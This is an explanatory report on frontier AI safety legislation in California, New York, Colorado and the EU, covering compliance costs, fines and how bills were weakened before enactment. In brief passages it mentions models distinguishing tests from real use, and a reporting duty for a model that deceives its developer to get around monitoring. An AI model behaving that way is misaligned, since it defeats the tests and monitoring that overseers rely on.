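# Cheap and costly AI safety requirements: which ones governments adopt, and why

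## What makes a safety requirement cheap or costly?

Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted an AI safety law for the companies that train the most powerful models. These laws mostly require companies to publish documents, report dangerous incidents and follow procedures they write themselves. Governments have less often paid for tests of the models, ordered outside checks or restricted the computing power that developers may use. A measure can be cheap for a company but expensive for a treasury, or the reverse, which complicates the common explanation that lawmakers pick what is cheap.

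A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Several US states define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Illinois sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York uses the same threshold, and its law excludes companies that only use a model or build products on someone else's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. The European Commission estimates that training a model with that many operations costs tens of millions,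 and says that only a handful of companies make the models its rules single out.

Governments worry that these few companies' models might help people cause serious harm, or might cause it without anyone intending it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the Assembly's final debate (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Because evidence on such risks arrives slowly, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they make rules early, they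 may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority that something dangerous has happened. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer meets its legal duties or follows its own framework. A licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model, and that an authority can refuse. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule's duties apply to a model. Developers are allowed to cross it. A compute limit caps or bans the computing power that anyone may build, sell or use for AI.

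Most of the enacted duties are disclosure rules or procedural rules. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report information but does not set a level of safety it must reach. A procedural rule requires a company to have and follow a process, but the company largely chooses what the process contains.

### Four kinds of cost

Compliance cost is what a regulated company spends or gives up to obey a rule. People usually count the spending on lawyers, engineers and paperwork, but what the company gives up can matter far more. A developer that must hold back a finished model for six months may spend almost nothing on the delay and still lose a great deal.

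Fiscal cost is what a government spends to administer, test and enforce a requirement. Incident reporting can cost a government far more than it costs a developer. A developer with no incidents files nothing, but officials still have to be available to read any reports that arrive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that this takes a lasting commitment of money and staff. It gives the example of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which may spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber-incident reports. A frontier AI law would cover far fewer organisations, and the California Legislature's analysts expected the office that receives AI incident reports to need perhaps the low millions of dollars a year.

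The cost to the wider economy includes products that never reach the market and, in the view of many American commentators, ground lost to China. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of available apps off the Google Play Store. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) works through the official estimate for a Californian privacy rule, in which 120 hours of work per business, or about $6,800, comes to $354 million across 52,326 businesses. Both figures come from rules that apply across a whole economy. A frontier AI rule with several times the paperwork might bind only a dozen firms. Thresholds of computation and revenue limit how many firms a rule covers, and so keep the total cost down almost regardless of what the rule requires of each one.

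Political cost is what a legislator risks by backing a measure. It can be high even when a bill requires little of companies. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, insisted that it would not require many changes at the vast majority of AI companies, a claim that Rinehart (2025) quotes and disputes in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US campaign group that may spend without limit), announced that it would target him, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025). One industry group had by then spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. A compulsory six-month wait before release has a different mix of costs, since it would take very little public money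 but a developer might find it worse than any amount of paperwork.

### Rules that copy what companies already do

A rule's added cost comes from what it makes a company do beyond what the company would have done anyway. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such efforts were voluntary. For such a company, a law that requires a published framework adds some legal review and the risk of a fine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to California's legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed.

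Anthropic's letter, which the California Legislature's analysis reproduces, also contains the best reason for passing such a rule. Competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure, and a legal duty removes that option for all of them. Every company has to write a framework if it lacks one, and cannot quietly drop it later. On this view, most of the cost comes later, when a developer would rather not follow its own policy, and forecasts of staff hours don't include that cost.

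It is less certain how much the rule constrains a developer with weak safety practices. SB 53 sets no standard for what a framework must contain, so a reluctant developer can write an undemanding one. The law may also not cover such a developer. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the $500 million revenue threshold exempts smaller developers of powerful models from the main duties, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. These groups also opposed the bill on other grounds, but this particular objection seems right.

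### What the published estimates are worth

The published figures are forecasts, and several come from people with a stake in the answer. The Future Society was urging the EU to adopt stricter rules when it published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The analysis estimated that complying with the most demanding draft under consideration, which called for internal and external evaluations, documentation and a quality management system, would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. The share is smallest for the largest models, because documentation costs the same at every size and evaluation costs grow much more slowly than computing costs. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, compared with nearly €2 billion of investment.

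That denominator makes the bill look smaller because it includes the full purchase price of chips, which a developer can go on using for other models. O’Keefe and Frazier put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023, and the same bill is about 1.4% of that. This share is still small, and it may shrink as training gets more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020 and passes $1 billion by 2027. The more serious gap is that The Future Society counted salaries and fees but not the cost of releasing a model late.

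Official estimates tend to measure burden in hours. The US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that developers of the most powerful models and owners of large computing clusters report their activities to it every quarter, with developers also reporting on security and safety tests. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected the rule to affect between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company, but the figure would be 1,000 if only five were affected. Business groups told the department that its total was much too low.

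Rinehart then asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year compliance work, and they gave 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Rinehart later reported that the same method, applied to New York's original RAISE bill with audits included, gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year afterwards. Even 2,810 hours is less than a year and a half of one person's work. The chatbots' figures are guesses rather than measurements, and Rinehart concedes that all the numbers are "heroic". Official estimates have a poor record too. In 2018, Congress's auditors reviewed federal paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

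Audits cost more, and the cost rises with their depth. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that a check of a single system over a few weeks or months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a months-long review with internal documents and staff interviews costs $1 million or more, and continuous oversight costs several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to all three estimates, and some of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI models. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the trade association NetChoice opposed the Illinois audit mandate without giving a cost figure. It objected that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist, so a developer could not buy a compliant audit at any price. If that is even partly right, the price of early audits will depend on how scarce qualified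 auditors are.

All of these sums are tiny compared with a billion-dollar training run. Developers are more likely to dislike an audit because it gives outsiders access and because a bad finding could hold up a release.

The cost of licences and compute limits includes the training and research they prevent, so staff hours are the wrong unit for measuring it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something close to a licence, under which only developers that submit to oversight may train risky models, and argues that compliance would be a small fraction of development cost. Even if that is true, the cost could still be enormous if the authority refused permission. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines caps on the operations a developer may use, which cloud providers or counters built into chips could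 enforce. It finds that a cap at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic advances it catalogues. That figure excludes the value of the large models that the cap would have prevented developers from training.

The entries on visibility below are judgements about who would notice the measure at work.

| Measure | Who pays | Who sees it | Published estimate |
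|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework and model reports | Developer, in staff time | Anyone who looks | 1,070–2,810 hours in year one for a broader New York bill (Rinehart, using chatbots) |
| Quarterly reports to government | Developer; officials who read them | Mostly officials | 5,000 hours a year for 0–15 companies (US Commerce Department) |
| Incident reports | Developer after an incident; government all the time | The public, after a serious incident | Billions over ten years for a far wider cyber scheme (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*) |
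| Required evaluations and documentation | Developer | Few, unless results come out | 0.07–1.34% of investment per model (The Future Society) |
| Third-party audit | Developer, in fees and access | Readers of any published summary | $300,000 to several million dollars (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Testing by a public body | Taxpayers; developer, in staff time | Few | Depends on the body's budget |
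| Licence | Developer, through delay or refusal; government, for expert staff | The industry, and the public after a refusal | "Small fraction" of development cost (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) |
| Compute limit | Developers, chip makers and would-be users | The whole industry | About half of catalogued advances lost under a very tight cap (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*) |

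### Could AI make compliance cheap?

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the general argument over AI regulation, agree that AI systems will take over much of the compliance work. An AI agent could run safety tests on a new model, draft the transparency report, watch for incidents and answer the regulator's letters. They therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until compliance is cheap. In their example, a rule against the unauthorised export of dangerous model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary finds that an automated tool can identify which models the rule covers. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% and a price of at most $10,000 per model. This would cap developers' costs and give toolmakers a reason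 to build the tool.

They concede that the harmful capability might arrive before the tool does, and that officials may struggle to measure a firm's actual compliance costs. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Using AI to run the tests does not by itself fix that problem.

Paul Ohm, a law professor, expects automation to bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier, who discuss his essay, expect higher costs to remain, including those of physical security for data centres, some testing that needs human ingenuity, and any requirement to wait a fixed time, such as six months. Automation would thus mostly reduce the cost of paperwork and routine testing, which were not very expensive to begin with, and would not reduce the cost of delays and prohibitions. Brundage and colleagues think automation could make audits cheaper, but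 that rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more thorough checks.

### What a breach costs

A company deciding whether to obey a rule also considers the penalty for breaking it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. For a very large developer with an assumed revenue of $10 billion a quarter, the maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue.

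The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that the state detects the breach and wins its case. The EU ties its maximum fine to the size of the company. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI UK, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion.

| Probability of detection and penalty | Expected penalty, $1 million fine | Time the developer takes to earn it | Expected penalty, 3% of turnover |
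|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | 8 seconds | $12 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | 79 seconds | $120 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | 7 minutes | $600 million |
| 100% | $1 million | 13 minutes | $1.2 billion |

Suppose that skipping a promised test lets the company release a model a week early and raises that week's revenue by 1%, or about $7.7 million. A single Californian fine would be less than that even if detection were certain. At a 10% chance of detection, the company would have to commit 77 separate violations for the expected penalty to match the gain. Under the EU's maximum fine, a 1% chance of detection would be enough. Both columns assume the maximum fine, which courts don't have to impose.

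The calculation leaves out some deterrents. Customers may react badly to a proven breach, and victims who sue could use a developer's own risk assessments and incident reports as evidence. The fine also weighs more on smaller companies. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue. California's business groups called that excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and it may well be excessive for a late form.

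## What was removed from California's bills before one became law?

California's legislature passed two frontier AI bills in two years, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The bills cover much the same companies and dangers, so comparing them shows fairly precisely what Wiener gave up to get a law.

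### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and build the means to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

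If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or even use it internally for much beyond training and evaluation. No official had to approve a model in advance, so this was not a licence. The developer would judge the risk, and the state Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court, where a judge could compare the developer's protocol with those of its rivals. This was probably the costliest part of the bill for developers, because it could keep a finished product off the market and nobody could know beforehand which risks a court would find unreasonable.

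Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, two years earlier than the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of each audit report. They would also have had to report safety incidents, including any theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the computers the customer was using. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved binding rules for auditors and yearly updates to the compute threshold, creating a lasting cost for the state.

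The Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest newly trained model under the bill, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a billion-dollar training run, it would have been $100 million and $300 million. The penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, a limit legislators added late in the bill's passage.

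Silicon Valley opposed Wiener's first bill, which Newsom vetoed (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's place as the global hub of AI at tremendous risk. Anthropic, which later backed SB 53, was still criticizing the first bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" a year after the veto.

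### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so Newsom argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions. The governor wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, and worried about curtailing innovation. Yet Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, accepted that California might have to act alone, and called for severe, clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

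Taken literally, most of this supports a law that covers more models. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which is narrower. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue threshold, applies regardless of where a model is deployed, and caps the fine at $1 million.

The vetoed bill and the signed one differed most in how much a developer had to do and how much it could lose. The objection to size thresholds can hardly have been decisive by itself, because SB 53 uses a threshold based on a developer's size. Newsom's decisions can be defended as consistent, since a badly placed threshold does less damage when it triggers only paperwork, and by 2025 he had the evidence review he had called for in his veto message, from an expert working group that favoured starting with disclosure. But the same group cautioned against such thresholds and called third-party risk assessment essential,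 and SB 53 followed neither recommendation.

### Seven weeks in the summer of 2025

SB 53 began as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, before amendments in July added the transparency duties, according to the California Legislature's later analysis. The May vote therefore doesn't show that the Senate unanimously supported regulating frontier developers. The Senate's final vote was 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

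On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee considered a stronger version, and Wiener agreed to add audits, a scale of penalties and a duty to publish the thresholds at which a developer considers a model dangerous. Legislators had removed much of this by 5 September. According to the California Legislature's analysis for the 11 September hearing, which lists the changes, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

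**Audits.** From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The California Legislature's July analysis argued that no teacher would let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. It conceded that few qualified auditors existed, but argued that the delay until 2030 would fix this because a guaranteed market would give people a reason to enter the business. This was a reasonable answer, but legislators dropped the audits about seven weeks later. California returned to the subject in 2026.

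Dropping the audits made compliance easier and less expensive for large developers, which no longer had to pay auditors or, more importantly, let auditors see their records. The state also saved a little, because the Attorney General would have received a summary of every audit. But the state loses part of that saving if it enforces the law, because it must then gather evidence that developers would have paid for.

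Besides checking whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, the auditor would have had to identify any passages too unclear for anyone to tell. This second task got less attention. If a developer had used vague wording to protect itself, the auditor would have reported that wording to the Attorney General.

**Penalties.** The September analysis describes the maximum penalty as falling from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly committed a dangerous violation for at least the second time, and the maximum for lesser violations went up.

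| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in July | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous, such as a late report | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation at no charge | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

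The enacted law ties each fine to the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose a fine near $1 million for a late form. Still, the change lowered fines only for the worst repeat offenders. Business groups had asked for a 60-day right to correct mistakes, but they lost even the 30 days that the July version gave them. The amendment does not seem to have favored the industry as a whole, although it did help the companies most at risk of a $10 million fine.

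In July the bill covered developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a threshold Anthropic had recently suggested in its own transparency proposal. Legislators raised it to $500 million. This lowered compliance costs for frontier developers with revenue between the two figures, because they no longer had to write a framework or publish risk assessments. They must still publish a short report on each new model, but it can contain little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

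The same amendment extended the bill to developers that the July version had left out. Under the July text, a company that trains a frontier model on investors' money and has revenue below $100 million would have had no duties. It now has to publish the short report and notify the state of serious incidents. The burden is small, and the fines in the enacted law apply only to large developers.

A related change removed large developers' smaller models from the bill. The July text covered all of these developers' general-purpose models and required developers to explain why they left any out of their safety protocols. Now the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That spares large developers some testing and documentation, but Newsom had warned that smaller models might prove as dangerous as big ones.

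The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them. The enacted law requires a report only if the theft or access results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model must also be reported only if it kills or injures someone, whereas the July version included damage to property. The enacted law also dropped a requirement that developers tell the state when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds.

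Developers must still report one kind of incident even if no one has been hurt. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The requirement doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

These changes lowered compliance costs for developers, which have fewer events to investigate and report, and fiscal costs for the office that reviews the reports. I think they were the most damaging of the September amendments.

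Nobody can take back stolen model weights, so an authority that learns of the theft only after someone is injured has lost most of its chance to act.

The July text of SB 53 gave whistleblower protections to all employees, and to contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside firms they hired for safety work. Business groups objected that treating contractors as employees could cause legal confusion elsewhere. The enacted protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations, including those of SB 53.

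This lowered developers' legal exposure and shifted the risk to the people who might speak up. As the September analysis points out, outside testers and auditors lost their protection. They are often best placed to notice that a company's published account of its testing is wrong. Legislators removed their protection in the same round of amendments that removed the compulsory audits.

**Internal use.** Developers often use a new model inside the company for some time before releasing it. The July version required them to publish their assessments of the catastrophic risks from such use. The law instead requires them to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and exempts the summaries from public records requests. This change spared large developers the commercial cost of disclosing unreleased work, but the state must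 now bear the cost of receiving the summaries and keeping them secure. Business groups still called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the material. Confidentiality is better justified here than elsewhere in the bill, because a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the developer's reasoning.

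Several smaller amendments also reduced costs.

| Change | Cost lowered, and for whom |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers; the Department of Technology now only recommends changes to legislators | Compliance cost, for developers that a regulator might have brought in without a new vote |
| Frameworks no longer have to describe safety measures "in specific detail" | Staff time and the exposure of sensitive information, for large developers |
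| Reports on new models no longer have to explain the reasoning behind the decision to release | Staff time and legal exposure, for large developers |
| The ban on false statements gained an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith | Legal exposure, for all frontier developers |
| State law now overrides recent local rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | The cost of following several sets of rules, for all frontier developers |

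Legislators also narrowed the range of cyberattacks covered by the definition of catastrophic risk. The July text included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted text includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker disable a power grid therefore seems to fall outside the definition, and a large developer has no duty under SB 53 to assess that risk. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

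The concessions did not win over the bill's main opponents. The September analysis still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic was not on the list of supporters in July but had joined it by September.

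### What the law still requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

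Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees responsible for safety may report concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

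Two duties go beyond paperwork. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or about whether it is following the framework. The state can fine it for breaking either duty. The duty to comply became more explicit between July and September. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol. The final text adds "comply with" and lists a breach of the framework among the violations that the Attorney General can punish. The September analysis does not list this change, perhaps because it lists only changes that narrowed the bill.

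The part of SB 53 that would need the most public money is CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and its funding is not guaranteed. The section that sets up a consortium for the cluster takes effect only if legislators appropriate the money in a separate measure. Even then, the consortium's task is to write a plan, and its members are unpaid.

### Verification given up, or duties gained?

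Perhaps the best criticism of the law that passed is in the committee's own July analysis, which argued that transparency means little without accountability and that achieving the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification". The September version falls short of that standard. The September analysis calls the enforcement provisions much more lenient than those of SB 1047 and notes that the deleted audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

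Supporters such as Anthropic answered that a modest legal duty is a large improvement on a voluntary promise, which a company might drop under competitive pressure. Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, and its allies wrote in July that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. They meant this as an argument for the bill, though a critic could cite it to question whether the bill would change much.

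The defenders could have strengthened their case by pointing out that SB 53's penalties apply much earlier than SB 1047's would have. SB 1047's enormous penalties would have applied only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger. Until then, if a developer ignored its protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance but could not have collected the 10% penalty. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody was ever in danger, though the fine is much smaller.

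The state may not find out when a developer breaks its own framework, but disclosure rules can help. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, then skips the test to launch two weeks sooner. Its report on the model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. An honest report would reveal the breach, and a dishonest one would be a further violation. In this case, disclosure does much of what an auditor would do, at almost no cost to the state.

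A developer could promise in its framework that only a few named engineers can copy the model's weights, then give hundreds of people access, and its published report would not have to reveal this. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted safety protocol on request and the full report of an auditor with access to internal records. SB 53 has neither provision. It requires the developer to keep any redacted information for five years, but the Attorney General would first need a reason to look for it, most likely a tip from one of the employees the law still protects. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" limits on access, even a tip might not establish a violation.

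## Did other governments make the same choice?

New York at first chose differently. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a month before SB 53 gained its transparency duties, and the bill contained the kind of release ban that Newsom had vetoed in California. Within ten months, New York replaced that text with one that closely follows SB 53. Colorado and the European Union also cut back AI rules in 2026, but mostly those for businesses that use AI in decisions about people. The EU kept its duties on frontier developers and has begun to enforce them. China checks models before release more than any of these governments does, but mainly to control political content.

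### New York's ban on unsafe releases

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, only after legislators had agreed to change it, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the agreed replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The replacement repeals the entire June text and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer will have to comply with the June version.

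The table compares the bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amended law, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | June 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Gone |
| Safeguards | Developer must have "appropriate safeguards" against that risk | Developer must follow the measures in its own framework | Weaker |
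| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results | Weaker, but more public |
| Officials' access to the safety document | Almost complete copy on request | Developer keeps the redacted parts for five years | Weaker |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Weaker |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney General may seek them | Law provides only for fines | Gone |
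| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone dies or suffers injury | Weaker |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Tighter |
| Following one's own framework | Developer must "implement" it | Developer must also "comply with" it, and can be fined for a breach | Tighter |
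| False statements | Illegal if the developer knows they are false | Illegal unless reasonable and made in good faith | Tighter |
| Size of disaster covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Tighter |
| Companies with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier training | Annual revenue above $500 million | Depends on the company |
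| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Short report on each model, and incident reports | Tighter |

The release ban would have cost developers the most. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists it under "strict liability", although a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable. The June text also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by keeping an unsafe model for its own staff. The amended law counts only release to third parties as deployment. For internal use, it requires only the same confidential risk summaries as California's law.

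Suppose a developer's tests suggest its new model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, and the developer's framework permits release with a filter. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop the release because the filter was not good enough. The amended law would require the state to show something narrower, for example that the developer never installed the filter or described it falsely.

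Legislators had already removed compulsory audits and a section protecting employees, both of which were in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* as introduced in March 2025. The audits were already gone from the bill that passed in June, although *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that they disappeared from the signed text. They were therefore removed before Hochul's negotiations, during which the release ban was dropped.

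New York also added provisions that California's law lacks. The amended act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules, may require further reporting, and must publish a yearly report from 2028. Large developers share the scheme's full running costs. They must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years, and may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without one. The law gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement only resembles a licence. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

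These additions count against the idea that lawmakers simply avoid public spending. New York dropped a release ban that needed little public money beyond the occasional lawsuit, yet it created a regulator that needs permanent staff and made a handful of rich companies pay for it. The provisions it dropped were the ones that could have stopped a developer from doing what it wanted.

However, New York is weaker evidence of a general pattern than it first appears, because it did not decide independently of California what a safety law should contain. Its amended definitions of a catastrophic risk and a reportable incident are close to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the purpose of the changes as closer alignment with SB 53.

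### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at school. It would have applied to ordinary employers and lenders as well as software companies, so even a modest duty would have cost a lot in total. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement during a legal challenge, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May. SB 189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

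SB 189 dropped the requirements for risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, which Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* calls two of the 2024 law's most burdensome. In an impact assessment, a business examines how a system might treat some groups unfairly and records what it has done about it. The 2024 law had also required businesses to take steps to prevent their systems from discriminating. Scace writes that the new law deals mainly with notice, and its sponsor called it "more of a notice bill".

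The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a business to tell people that it uses an automated system in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. The person can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. Software developers must describe a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations to their business customers.

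Human review could be expensive. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. A bank that rejects thousands of applicants could need a team for this. But a business has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so it can argue that a proper review costs too much.

The surviving rights can help a person who has just lost a flat because of an error in a credit file. They help much less against discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision. A business that assesses its system can compare thousands of decisions and find that it rejects qualified applicants from one group twice as often. Colorado dropped the requirement for such assessments, which was the main tool for finding systematic mistakes. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and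 SB 189 is stricter in one respect. Mondaq notes that it voids contract clauses that would make somebody else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such systems.

### What the European Union kept and what it delayed

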